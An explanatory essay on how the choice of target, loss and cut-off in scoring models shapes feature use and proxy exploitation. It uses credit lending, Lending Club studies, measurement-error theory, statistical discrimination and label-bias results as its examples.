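# How stated objectives shape feature use and proxy exploitation in learned models

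## From a stated goal to a trained model

A machine-learning model that scores people is a rule that a computer fits to past cases. Each case has features, which are inputs such as income, age and repayment history, and a target, or label, which is the recorded result the rule must predict. People start with a stated objective, a goal in ordinary words such as "find low-risk customers" or "find the sickest patients". The intended outcome is what they actually want to know or achieve, and often no database records it. Before the model can be fitted, someone has to choose a column of data as the target to stand in for that outcome. This choice affects which features the model relies on, and it can produce a model that predicts the column well but serves the goal poorly.

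An invented lender can show the steps. Its managers ask for a model that finds low-risk customers, and its analysts get to work.

### From the request to a decision

The analysts need a target, and a common choice is whether an approved borrower defaulted within 12 months, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. They also need a definition of default. The Basel banking rules (Bank for International Settlements, 2022) count a default when the bank thinks a borrower is unlikely to pay in full, or when a material debt is more than 90 days past due. National supervisors may extend the 90 days to as many as 180 for some retail products. American credit scores look further ahead than 12 months. Scores built on credit-bureau files predict whether a person will fall 90 or more days behind on any obligation in the next 24 months, according to *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?* (2017), an article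 from the credit-scoring company VantageScore. The target covers only approved borrowers because rejected applicants have no repayment record for the loan they didn't get. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) fills this gap with the rejected applicants' records on other debts.

The analysts then choose a loss function, the rule that scores the model's errors. A common one for yes-or-no targets is the log loss. If the model gives a borrower a 10% chance of default and the borrower repays, the loss is −ln(0.9), about 0.11. If the borrower defaults, it is −ln(0.1), about 2.30. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the average loss over past loans as low as the analysts can get it. Suppose a share *q* of borrowers with the same features default, and the model gives each of them a default probability *p*. Their average loss is −*q* ln(*p*) − (1−*q*) ln(1−*p*), which is smallest when *p*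 equals *q*, so this loss pulls the estimates towards the default rates in the data. A feature gets weight to the extent that it helps the estimates match those rates, whether it causes default, merely accompanies it, or stands in for something the lender would not want to be seen using.

The model now produces probabilities, but the lender still needs a cut-off. If a repaid loan earns $100 and a default costs $900, approving pays on average when the chance of default is below 100/(100+900), or 10%. A more cautious lender sets the cut-off lower. That changes who gets a loan but not the model's feature use (how far its output depends on each feature). Changing the loss function can change feature use. If the analysts weight each default by the dollars lost, the fitting will favour features that predict expensive defaults over those that predict frequent ones.

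Analysts usually judge the trained model on loans they kept out of training. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that the model gives a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random repayer; 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Calibration is how closely the model's estimates match actual default rates. Of the borrowers with an estimate of 10%, for example, about 10% should default. A model can rank borrowers well without being calibrated, and vice versa. Halving every estimate from a well-calibrated model leaves its AUC unchanged but makes the estimates too low by a factor of two. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) points out that conventional credit scores are designed only to rank borrowers against one another, so they cannot forecast a rise in defaults across the whole economy. Both AUC and calibration compare the model with the recorded target, so a high AUC for 12-month default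 is no evidence that 12-month default was the right thing to predict.

### The same words, other targets

"Low-risk" could equally have meant "never pays late" or "loses us little money". Both readings are reasonable, and each would lead the model to rely on different features.

VantageScore explains that a single payment 30 days late does limited damage to a credit score because the score is meant to predict delays of 90 days or more. A lender that trained a model to predict any delay of 30 days would presumably find that late payment more useful. It might also use whether the borrower has set up automatic payments, which probably has more to do with forgetfulness than with solvency.

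The clearest evidence on monetary objectives comes from Lending Club, an American platform on which individuals lent to one another. *The use of profit scoring as an alternative to credit scoring systems* (Serrano-Cinca and Gutiérrez-Nieto, 2016) examined 40,901 of its loans and found that the average loan amount did not differ significantly between failed and repaid loans. Loan amount alone therefore helps little in predicting default, but it is almost essential for predicting dollars lost, since a default on $30,000 can cost ten times as much as one on $3,000.

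The paper goes a step further and uses the lender's rate of return as the target, which counts interest earned as well as money lost. In its example, three people each borrow $100 at 10% and pay back $110, $102 and $5. A default target puts the last two in the same class, though the lender made 2% on one and lost 95% on the other. In the actual data, credit card loans defaulted slightly more often than car loans (9.29% against 8.84%) but returned more (6.27% against 4.54%). The two targets do overlap, since small business loans did badly on both, with 20.44% defaulting and a return of −3.10%.

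Of the features in the study, the interest rate best shows the effect of the target. A high rate counts against a loan when the target is default and in its favour when the target is return. Failed loans had carried higher rates than repaid ones, 12.75% against 11.14% on average, so a high rate predicts default. But when loans are ranked by return, higher rates go with higher ranks (a correlation of 0.70), and the rate alone accounts for nearly all of the regression's explanatory power. This correlation depends on using ranks. In raw returns, where near-total losses weigh heavily, it is close to zero.

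A lender who used the default model to pick the 100 best later loans would have earned 5.98%, compared with 11.92% using the return model. The gap is large, but it comes from a small selection on one platform over six months, and the authors warn against applying their rules elsewhere. The return model's advantage seems likely to hold in other settings, though its size may not.

A default target also leaves out early repayment. Wang and Ni (2020), in *Improving Investment Suggestions for Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Lending*, labeled 1,123,895 Lending Club loans with both kinds of target. They describe a $6,000 loan at 14.99% that the borrower cleared after 16 months, paying $7,003 in total. This loan gets the best possible label under the default target, but the lender collects only $1,003 in interest, compared with the about $2,700 that their simple formula gives for the full three-year schedule.

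### Low chance, or little doubt

"Low risk" has a second ambiguity, whichever of these targets is chosen. It can mean a low estimated chance of default or little uncertainty about that estimate. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of models that may decline to predict, explains the difference with a coin. Before the first toss, nobody knows the coin's odds. After enough tosses, the odds are well known, but the next toss is as unpredictable as ever.

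Suppose that 2 of 100 past borrowers in one group defaulted, and 200 of 10,000 in another. The estimated default risk is 2% for both, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 7% for the small group and from about 1.7% to 2.3% for the large one. *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) recommends reporting such intervals instead of single numbers for this reason. A lender with a 5% cut-off would approve both groups based on the estimate, but would reject the small group if it used the top of the interval, even though both groups defaulted at the same rate.

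Banking rules are closer to the second lender's approach. BIS requires banks to add a margin of conservatism to their estimates, and a larger one where the data are poorer and the likely error is wider. This is sensible protection for a bank, but it also means that an applicant can count as riskier because the bank knows less about them. This applies to people with thin files, which are credit records with few accounts or few years of history. A manager who asks for low-risk customers has probably not decided between the two meanings, and the analysts may choose one without noticing.

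### Where the objective enters

In the lender's system, the objective enters through the target, the loss function and the cut-off, and the phrase "low-risk customers" never reaches the model. With a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, the objective can also enter as an instruction. A loan officer can paste an application into a prompt and ask whether it comes from a low-risk customer. This requires no target column for the task and no training on the lender's loans. The model receives the words themselves, and its earlier training determines how they affect the weight of each fact in the application. A rewording could therefore change feature use without retraining, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does and by how much.

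### Two things called a proxy

Writers on this subject use "proxy" for two things. A proxy target is an output label that stands in for an intended outcome, as loan default stands in for creditworthiness. A proxy feature is an input that predicts because it correlates with something else, as a neighbourhood may correlate with income or race. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, study features that correlate with a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as race or sex that law or policy forbids using as a basis for decisions. They note that their usage differs from the one in statistics, where a proxy replaces something hard to observe. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, makes the same distinction using the example of a parole board that predicts reconviction because it cannot observe reoffending. Tschantz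 grants that this could be called proxying but concentrates on features.

Tschantz also distinguishes between a feature being a proxy and a model using it as one. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" describes a correlation in the population. The claim that a scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race needs evidence that zip code affects the model's output, because a model can have access to a strong proxy feature and not use it.

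Distinguishing the target from the features matters in practice because the remedies differ. Deleting zip code doesn't fix a badly chosen label, and zip code remains just as closely tied to race after the label is improved. The two problems can also combine. Suppose the lender's branches record late payments more strictly in some districts than in others. Neighbourhood will then predict recorded default better than it predicts inability to pay. A model that relies on neighbourhood is engaging in proxy exploitation, because it improves on the target with no matching gain in what the managers wanted.

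In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately combined label bias with proxy features in seven datasets. Label bias is a systematic difference between the target and the intended outcome, and they created it by changing favourable labels to unfavourable ones for a share of the disadvantaged group. They also made group membership easier to infer by adding a noisy copy of the protected attribute, or harder to infer by removing the features that best predicted it. They then tested the models on data with the original labels. Label bias together with proxy features could do far more harm than a shortage of training examples from the group, which usually gets more attention. This makes sense because a model without the protected attribute can reproduce a bias against a group only through features that reveal the group. The researchers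 chose the strength of the bias, up to changing every favourable label in the group, so the result shows that such harm is possible but not how often it occurs.

### What a recorded target can miss

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, use the term "target variable bias" for systematic differences between the outcome that decision-makers care about and the label in their data. They set out five sources of it, and a lender can meet them all:

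- Outcome measurement error arises when the label differs systematically from the thing it stands for, as default may differ from creditworthiness.
- Intervention effects arise when past decisions changed the outcome, as when an easier repayment plan kept a borrower from defaulting.
- Selective labels are outcomes on record only for people whom an earlier decision let through, such as repayment by approved borrowers.
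- Selection bias arises when facts about the applicants, recorded or not, shaped those earlier decisions, so that the data contain too many of some groups and too few of others.
- Confounding arises when something the model never receives, say a loan officer's impression from an interview, affected both the earlier decision and the outcome.

Measurement error can occur in any prediction task. The other four arise only when a decision affects the outcome, as it always does in lending. Guerdan and colleagues also point out that analysts can check predictions of the label against held-out data, but cannot check the label itself this way, because the data do not include the outcome it stands for. Analysts have to justify the label with other evidence.

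Better record-keeping would not be enough either. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that labels can be entirely accurate and still measure the wrong thing. The example is a 1995 project in which the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues built models to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Their neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86. A rule-learning program fitted to the same data produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The likely explanation was that doctors treated asthmatics more aggressively, often sending them straight to intensive care. The doctors wanted to know who would die if everyone got the same care, which is a counterfactual outcome, but the records, though accurate, only showed who died under the care each patient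 actually got.

Tal calls this target specification bias. It can arise even when the label and the goal are the same kind of thing, here death from pneumonia. In the better-known mismatch they are different things, as when a health care algorithm predicts spending instead of medical need. The lender faces target specification bias too, because it wants to know whether this applicant would repay this loan on these terms, but its data cover other people's loans, on terms that earlier loan officers chose. If those officers gave self-employed applicants smaller loans, and the applicants repaid them, self-employment will look safer than it would with full-size loans.

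Tal argues that a label is a stand-in for what decision-makers want to know, so matching it cannot be the whole of accuracy. This is a reply to the objection that machine learning was only ever meant to predict the actual world. The objection seems right for a bank that wants to forecast next year's losses under an unchanged policy. It no longer holds when the prediction is used to decide who gets a loan or a hospital bed, because acting on the prediction changes the conditions that produced the data.

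Researchers have used several methods to study how a stated goal affects the features a model uses, and each method suits a different question. Statistical theory can be used to derive how much weight an ideal learner would give a noisy signal or a proxy feature, under assumptions that real data may not meet. In controlled experiments, researchers choose the target, reward or wording, so they can tell whether changing it caused a change in feature use or a gain on the proxy alone, though perhaps not how large the effect would be in a working bank. Audits of deployed systems show what happened to actual patients and applicants, but usually not what would have happened under another target. Studies of practitioners help show why a team chose its target and whether anyone questioned it. Tests of detection methods measure whether an outsider can find a proxy feature inside a model, and they are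 most informative when the experimenters planted the feature and know the answer.

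## How a prediction weighs noisy signals against proxy features

After the lender has chosen a target, its analysts still have to work with features that measure things badly. An applicant's stated income may be a guess, and one year of repayment history reveals less about a borrower's habits than ten. Features like these are noisy signals, meaning they carry relevant information but with error. Under simple assumptions, statisticians can calculate exactly how much weight a noisy signal should get when the only aim is accurate prediction, and where the rest of the weight should go. Some of the rest goes to proxy features, even when nobody involved is prejudiced or careless. A model that weights neighbourhood heavily and repayment history lightly may therefore simply be the most accurate model the data allow.

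### Error in a single feature

Let *Q* be the quality the lender would like to know, such as how dependably a person repays debts, and let *S* be the signal in the records. The simplest model of error is *S* = *Q* + *e*, where *e* averages zero and is unrelated to *Q* and to everything else in the data. Statisticians call this classical measurement error. It makes the signal more spread out than the truth, because the variance of *S* (its average squared distance from its mean) is the variance of *Q* plus the variance of *e*. The reliability of the signal is the share of that total that comes from *Q*:

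reliability = Var(*Q*) / (Var(*Q*) + Var(*e*))

Suppose some outcome rises by β for every unit of *Q*. If the analysts fit a least-squares line predicting the outcome from *S*, its slope will be β times the reliability. When the error varies as much as the quality does, the reliability is 0.5 and the slope is half of β. This shrinkage is called attenuation. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, give the version for many features. Their result holds even with unlimited data, so a larger sample does not remove the attenuation.

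The slope shrinks because an extreme signal is usually part luck. With a reliability of 0.5, people who score 2 points above the average are on average only 1 point above it in true quality, so a lender who took their scores at face value would overestimate them. In *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, Aigner and Cain (1977) write the best prediction of quality as the weighted average (1 − γ)α + γ*S*, where γ is the reliability, α is the mean of the person's group and *S* is the person's score. The formula is exact when quality and error both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). As the signal becomes less reliable, the prediction moves towards the group mean.

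Khani and Liang note that in linear regression with unlimited data, random error in the target does not change the estimated weights. Label bias, which is not random, can change them no matter how much data is available.

### Where the weight goes

Suppose the lender also sees a proxy feature *P*, such as the average income of the applicant's neighbourhood, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Quality is *Q* = 0.5*P* + *u*, where *u* is the part of quality that *P* doesn't predict. Since *u* has variance 0.75, *Q* has variance 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The signal is still *S* = *Q* + *e*, where the error *e* has variance *v*.

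Before the analysts look at *S*, their best guess at *Q* is 0.5*P*, which leaves a variance of 0.75 unexplained. The signal adds something new only where it departs from that guess. The departure, *S* − 0.5*P*, equals *u* + *e*. Its variance is 0.75 + *v*, of which the share 0.75/(0.75 + *v*) reflects real quality. So the best prediction is 0.5*P* plus that share of the departure, and collecting terms gives the two weights:

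weight on *S* = 0.75 / (0.75 + *v*)

weight on *P* = 0.5*v* / (0.75 + *v*)

| Error variance *v* | Reliability of *S* | Weight on *S* | Weight on *P* | Variance unexplained by *S* alone | Variance unexplained by *S* and *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

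*P* has the same relationship to quality in every row, with a correlation of 0.5. It gets no weight when the signal is perfect, and it gains weight only because the signal gets noisier.

The weights in the bottom row understate the signal's importance because they are per unit, and that much error gives the signal a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 2. A typical difference in *S* moves the prediction by 2 × 0.20 = 0.40, the same as a typical difference in *P*. The equal effects make sense because either feature alone would explain a quarter of the variance in quality.

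Because the model puts weight on *P*, applicants of identical true quality get different predictions if they come from different neighbourhoods. If one neighbourhood is a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below, the predictions differ on average by twice the weight on *P*. That difference is 0.25 when *v* is 0.25, and 0.80 when *v* is 3. The last two columns show how much deleting the proxy to avoid this would raise the unexplained variance. It rises only from 0.19 to 0.20 with the good signal, but from 0.60 to 0.75 with the bad one. A real model would probably recover some of that loss through other correlates of neighbourhood. A lender that wants to stop relying on a proxy feature may do better to improve the signal first.

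The theory also implies that weight should shift from proxies back to a signal when the signal improves. *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination* (2001) tests this on wages. Employers know little about a new worker beyond easily observed facts such as education, but they learn more as the worker stays on the job. The paper predicts that the weight on education should fall with time and the weight on hard-to-observe traits should rise, and it finds support for this in American survey data on young men's wages, schooling and test scores. Although these learners were employers rather than software, the prediction requires only that they use information efficiently.

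A learner may also use a proxy because it has too little data, even when its signals are free of noise. Khani and Liang (2020) study this case in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. In their simplest example, the target is 2*a* + 2*b*, and the learner sees a single training case with *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and target 2. It picks the weights that fit this case with the smallest sum of squares, which are 2 on *a* and 0 on *b*. If a redundant feature equal to *a* + 2*b* is added, the learner puts a weight of 1 on *a* and 1 on the new feature, which happens to give the correct formula, 2*a* + 2*b*. If the redundant feature were *a* − 2*b* instead, the same training case would lead to 2*a* − 2*b*, which is worse than the result without the feature. So with scarce data a proxy can help or hurt, and the training data alone may not settle which.

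### When the correlate is a group

Group membership can itself serve as *P*. In their earlier paper, Khani and Liang show that noise then causes unequal errors between groups even if everyone's signal is equally noisy. In their example, true quality averages 1 in the larger group and 4 in a group half its size. Quality has a variance of 0.5 in the larger group and 1 in the smaller, and the noise variance is 1 for everyone. A single line fitted to everyone has a slope of 8/11, about 0.73, and pulls predictions towards the overall mean of 2. The average prediction is therefore about 3.45 instead of 4 for the smaller group, and about 1.27 instead of 1 for the larger group.

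If the analysts add group membership as a feature, the average prediction for each group becomes correct. But by the paper's formula, the weight on the signal falls to 0.40, and membership in the smaller group adds 1.8 points to the prediction. Two people with the same true quality but in different groups now get predictions that are, on average, 1.8 points apart. The analysts must accept either incorrect group averages or different predictions for people of equal quality, and more data of the same kind will not remove this tradeoff. A less noisy signal would reduce both problems. The paper suggests measuring features repeatedly so that analysts can estimate the noise and correct for it.

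Khani and Liang checked the theory by adding noise to three real datasets, which covered crime rates in 1,994 American communities, the final grades of 649 school students and the grades of 20,798 law students. The weight on group membership rose with the noise wherever the groups had different averages. Male and female law students had almost the same average, and the gap between their average errors did not grow. None of these datasets meets the theory's assumptions, which makes the agreement more persuasive. But because the researchers added the noise themselves, the experiments can't show how much of the weight on group membership in ordinary models comes from measurement error.

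A model can also keep giving weight to group membership after the difference between the groups has disappeared. The researchers reweighted the data so that the two groups had equal averages, simulating a change in society. In a model without group membership, the gap in average error between the groups disappeared immediately. In a model that included it, the gap shrank only as new data outweighed the old, falling to about 1/*K* of its original size after *K* new batches.

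### Strict and lenient cut-offs

So far we have assumed that everyone's signal is equally noisy. But lenders often have long records for some applicants and little credit history for others, and economists have measured such differences in the noise of credit scores.

Suppose two groups have the same distribution of true quality, normal with mean 0 and variance 1, but their signals have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.25. For a signal *S*, the best prediction is 0.8*S* in the well-measured group and 0.25*S* in the poorly measured one. The standard deviations of these predictions are the square roots of the reliabilities, 0.89 and 0.5, so predictions for the poorly measured group cluster closer to the mean.

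Now the lender approves everyone with a predicted quality above 1. About 16% of each group truly exceed that level, but only 13% of the well-measured group and 2% of the poorly measured group pass. Members of the poorly measured group need a signal of 4 to pass, while the others need 1.25. With a cut-off of −1, 84% of each group truly exceed the level, but 87% of the well-measured group and 98% of the poorly measured group pass. At a cut-off of 0, half of each group passes. A strict cut-off therefore excludes most people with uncertain records, while a lenient one admits nearly all of them.

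An applicant with an almost empty file will get an estimate near the average default risk, so a lender will approve them only if it would approve the average person. If the average risk is 6%, a lender with a 10% cut-off approves this applicant and one with a 3% cut-off does not, although both use the same model. The objective "find low-risk customers" sounds like the stricter rule, which would exclude most applicants with so little data.

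The result depends on the model having a separate slope for each group, or a feature such as length of credit history that serves the same purpose. If the groups are equally large and the analysts fit one slope to everybody, that slope is about 0.38. At a cut-off of 1, about 9% of the poorly measured group then pass, compared with only 1% of the well-measured group, because noise produces more extreme signals. The people approved from the poorly measured group would have an average quality of about 0.9, which is below the cut-off, compared with 2.4 for the others. Separate slopes would correct this mistake but, with a strict cut-off, would exclude most of the poorly measured group.

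Economists worked out this logic for hiring. Statistical discrimination means using a visible characteristic, such as race or sex, as a proxy for something relevant that the decision-maker can't see. It can happen without any hostility towards the group. Edmund Phelps (1972) started one branch of the theory in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, and Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, distinguish two cases in that work. If one group has a lower average skill, its members get lower wage offers than others with the same test score, because employers discount the score and rely partly on the group average. If the averages are equal but one group's scores are noisier, its high scorers get lower offers than the other group's high scorers, and its low scorers get higher offers than the other group's low scorers.

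Aigner and Cain read Phelps differently on the second case. They say he mostly assumed that test errors were equally large for Black and white workers but that ability varied more among Black workers, which would make the test more reliable for them. They found this implausible and cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students.

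Aigner and Cain also denied that Phelps had explained discrimination as economists define it, which is average pay out of proportion to a group's average productivity. If pay equals expected productivity, the gains of low scorers in a group with noisy scores offset the losses of its high scorers. The objection is sound when wages adjust freely but fails when the decision is yes or no, as they themselves show with a model in which employers hire only from the upper end of the scores. In their extreme case, the test is perfect for white workers and worthless for Black workers. Half the white workers and none of the Black workers meet the hiring standard, though the two groups are equally able. They thought this model fitted college admissions better than the labour market, and it seems to fit loan approval well too.

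The effect is stronger when places are scarce. Fang and Moro describe a model by Cornell and Welch (1996) in which each member of the dominant group can send employers more signals, much as a thick credit file contains more accounts than a thin one. As the number of candidates per job grows, the chance that the dominant group takes every job approaches one. Similarly, in the two-group example, about 1.3% of the well-measured group and 0.003% of the poorly measured group pass a cut-off of 2, a ratio of roughly 400 to 1.

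Noise in a signal may also change the quality being measured. In a model by Lundberg and Startz (1983), which Fang and Moro also review, workers decide how much to invest in their skills before they look for a job, and the best amount is proportional to the reliability of their signal. A worker with a reliability of 0.25 would invest less than a third as much as one with 0.8, because employers would notice less of the improvement. If reliability differed by group, data collected afterwards would show a real difference in average skill between the groups, which would make group membership more useful to a model trained on those data.

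### Charging for uncertainty

None of this requires a dislike of risk. The predictions above are plain expected values, and uncertain people lose or gain only through the position of the cut-off. Suppose the lender also dislikes uncertainty for its own sake. Aigner and Cain model an employer like this, who ranks workers by expected quality minus a penalty:

score = E(*Q* given *S*) − *k* × Var(*Q* given *S*)

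The second term contains the posterior variance, which is the uncertainty about a person's quality that remains after the employer sees the signal. It equals Var(*Q*) × (1 − reliability), so it is 0.2 in the well-measured group and 0.75 in the poorly measured one. The number *k* sets how heavily the employer penalizes this uncertainty. With *k* = 1, everyone in the well-measured group loses 0.2 points and everyone in the poorly measured group loses 0.75, whatever their signal. The table gives the share of each group that passes, with the well-measured group first.

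| Cut-off | No penalty | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% and 2% | 11% and 0.3% | 9% and 0.02% |
| 0 | 50% and 50% | 46% and 23% | 41% and 7% |
| −1 | 87% and 98% | 84% and 89% | 81% and 69% |

The penalty lowers the poorly measured group's pass rate at every cut-off, but not always below the other group's. At a cut-off of −1, uncertain applicants still pass more often with *k* = 0.5, but less often with the larger penalty. For any fixed *k*, they still pass more often if the cut-off is low enough. The margin of conservatism that banking rules add to risk estimates works in the same direction as *k*, as does judging applicants by the top of an interval.

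Aigner and Cain had doubts about their own model. White workers earned perhaps 10 to 30% more than Black workers with the same years of schooling, which seemed too much for risk aversion to explain. Large firms can absorb the risk of individual hiring mistakes, and employers who mind the risk least should bid up the wages of undervalued workers. A large penalty should also make it profitable to develop better tests. They also knew of no data in which Black workers out-earned white workers with the same low scores, as the model implies when the penalty is small. These are good reasons not to use the model to describe the American labour market in the 1970s, but they are weaker objections to using it to describe a scoring system, because the designers can write the penalty into the rule.

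### Dropping the noisy signal

Analysts often want a model with few features because it is easier to explain or less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. The lasso, a common way to get one, adds a penalty to the training loss proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty shrinks all the weights and sets the less useful ones to exactly zero, likely including the weight on a weak, noisy feature.

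Suppose the error variance in the example with *P* is 8. If the analysts put both features on the same scale and minimise half the mean squared error plus 0.35 times the sum of the absolute weights, *P* keeps a weight of 0.15 and *S* gets none. *S* still carries information, since adding it to *P* without a penalty would cut the unexplained variance from 0.75 to 0.69. This objective, the lasso, has no term for whether a feature is a personal record or a neighbourhood average, so it keeps whichever feature reduces the error more for the same weight.

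Omitting a feature amounts to measuring it with infinite noise, as Khani and Liang observe, so its correlates should again become more useful. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove a general result of this kind in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*. In their setup, an applicant's true value depends on their features and not on their group, *A* or *D*. Group *D* is disadvantaged in that the ratio of *A* members to *D* members rises with the value of the feature combination. A simple model, such as a short decision tree, sorts applicants into cells using only some of their features and scores everyone in a cell at the cell's average value. At least one cell must contain people of different values, since otherwise the model would not be a simplification.

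One theorem shows that a simple model that ignores group membership creates an incentive to add it, because adding it makes the selection more accurate. It also reduces the share of *D* members selected. The paper's example is a college that stops reading application essays. Suppose 50 of 100 *A* applicants and 20 of 100 *D* applicants wrote strong essays. A strong essay is worth 1 and a weak one 0. While the college reads essays, knowing an applicant's group doesn't help. Once it stops, all 200 applicants look alike, with an average value of 0.35. Knowing the group now splits them into averages of 0.5 and 0.2, and a college with 100 places would fill them all from *A*.

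The other theorem is that every simple model has a more complex alternative that does at least as well on both accuracy and the share of *D* members at every admission rate, and strictly better on both at some rate. In the example, a lottery for the 100 places would give an average value of 0.35 and an even split between the groups. If the college first admits the 20 *D* applicants with strong essays and then holds a lottery for the other 80 places, the average value rises to 0.42 and *D*'s share to 56%. This alternative uses group membership in favour of *D*, which is allowed under the theorem. Where the law forbids it, a lender or college might not be able to adopt the better rule.

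The proofs cover only simplification by cells, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that other definitions of simplicity could behave differently. They also see a parallel in Agan and Starr's field experiment on hiring. After some American jurisdictions barred employers from asking applicants about criminal records, racial gaps in callbacks widened. One interpretation is that employers without this information put more weight on race, which correlates with it. The experiment studied human employers, but it suggests that hiding a feature can increase reliance on a protected attribute.

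### The same weights as causal estimates

Attenuated slopes, group gaps, cut-offs and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorems all concern prediction. The causal question is what would happen to the outcome if *P* changed while quality stayed the same. If the outcome in the worked example depends on quality alone, *P* has no effect when quality is held fixed, yet a regression on *P* and a signal with error variance 1 gives *P* a coefficient of 0.29. That is the correct weight for prediction, but as an estimate of *P*'s effect it is entirely bias, so it does not show that richer neighbours make people repay.

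Leaving out the signal would make matters worse, since *P* alone gets a coefficient of 0.50. Econometricians have studied for decades whether a poor stand-in for quality is better than none. They call the stand-in a "proxy variable", which here means the signal *S*. McCallum (1972) and Wickens (1972), in *A Note on the Use of Proxy Variables*, concluded that including it never increases the bias in the other coefficient. Aigner (1974), in *MSE dominance of least squares with errors-of-observation*, summarises their advice as "one should always use the proxy" and tests it by mean squared error, which counts imprecision as well as bias. By that measure, the advice holds except in a limited range of cases. Carson (1983), in *On the Use of Ordinal and Dummy Explanatory Variables*, adds that the 1972 result rests on restrictive assumptions about how the variables correlate. He considers the case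 for using the stand-in fairly clear for predicting the outcome, but less so for estimating another variable's coefficient.

*Proxy variables and specification bias* (Frost, 1979) is a standard citation for the warning that including an imperfect stand-in need not reduce bias. The stand-in can fail to do so when its error is related to the other feature. Suppose the signal is a loan officer's rating with an error variance of 0.25, but officers also add a point for every unit of neighbourhood income, *P*. The coefficient on *P* becomes −0.625, which is further from the true value of zero than the 0.50 obtained without the rating. Predictions are still as accurate as they would be if officers added no points, because the regression subtracts those points.

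Adding a signal can also increase the total bias when two biases had been partly cancelling out. Suppose the outcome also depends on an unrecorded second cause that falls by 0.4 for each unit of *P*. With *P* alone, the biases of 0.50 and −0.40 sum to 0.10. Adding an accurate signal of quality, again with error variance 0.25, cuts the 0.50 to 0.125, so the total becomes −0.275. De Luca, Magnus and Peracchi (2018), in *Balanced Variable Addition in Linear Models*, examine this problem in general and work out when extra variables are a "balanced addition" that avoids it.

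Epidemiologists have had a similar debate about confounders of a treatment and its outcome. Greenland (1980) argued that adjusting for a mismeasured yes-or-no confounder gives an estimate between the unadjusted one and the truth, provided the error is unrelated to treatment and outcome. *On the Non-Monotonicity of a Non-Differentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder* (2021) recounts that Ogburn and VanderWeele (2012) found exceptions and a condition that rules them out. It adds conditions for cases where the confounder's effect has opposite directions in treated and untreated people. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (2024) extends the guarantee to confounders measured on a scale. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016) emphasises that adjustment cannot remove all of the bias, even where it helps.

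Analysts can sometimes bound the bias that remains when a proxy replaces the true variable. Pratt and Krasker (1986), in *Bounding the Effects of Proxy Variables on Regression Coefficients*, derive a range that must contain each true coefficient, given a minimum correlation between the proxy and the true variable. Bollinger and Minier (2015), in *On the Robustness of Coefficient Estimates to the Inclusion of Proxy Variables*, consider several proxies for one hidden variable. Including all of them leaves the least bias in the other coefficients, provided the proxies carry no other information about the outcome and relate to the other features only through the hidden variable. They applied this to economic growth across countries, using literacy and two school enrolment rates as proxies for human capital (a population's skills and education). They could not distinguish the effect of investment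 from zero, although earlier robustness tests, which had tried the proxies in varying combinations, had found a reliable effect.

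## What happens when the target differs from the outcome people want

The calculations so far assumed that the analysts train the model on the outcome they care about. In that case, an extra feature never hurts, given enough data. When the target is biased, an extra feature will still improve predictions of the target, but it can worsen predictions of the intended outcome. Separately, even when the target is correct, a model's predictions may differ more between groups than the outcomes do. It matters which problem the analysts have, because one remedy for a biased target is to remove a feature, while one remedy for inflated gaps between groups is to add one.

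### When to leave a feature out

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, work out when an extra feature does harm. Let *Y* be the intended outcome, such as offending, and *Y*′ the target, such as arrest. The analysts already use a set of features *X* and are deciding whether to add *Z*. The full model's prediction, *F*, is the average of *Y*′ among people with the same *X* and *Z*, while the reduced model uses only *X*. The paper's Theorem 1 compares their mean squared errors as predictions of *Y*. After a small rearrangement it reads:

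error of full model − error of reduced model = E[Var(*F* given *X*)] − 2 × E[Cov(*F*, *Y* given *X*)]

The variance term measures how much *Z* changes the predictions for people with the same *X*. The covariance term measures whether those changes follow the intended outcome, and it is negative if they tend to go in the opposite direction. Adding *Z* helps only if twice the covariance exceeds the variance. If the covariance is zero or negative, the full model is worse, unless *Z* doesn't change the predictions.

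The result is easier to use when *Z* has a constant weight *c* in the full model. Let *b* be the weight it would get if the analysts could train on *Y*, and let *V* be the variance in *Z* that *X* doesn't predict. The difference in error is then

*V* × [(*c* − *b*)² − *b*²]

Leaving a feature out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the analysts should drop *Z* if the right weight, *b*, is closer to zero than to *c*. If *c* is 0.4, for example, they should keep *Z* when *b* is 0.3 but drop it when *b* is 0.1.

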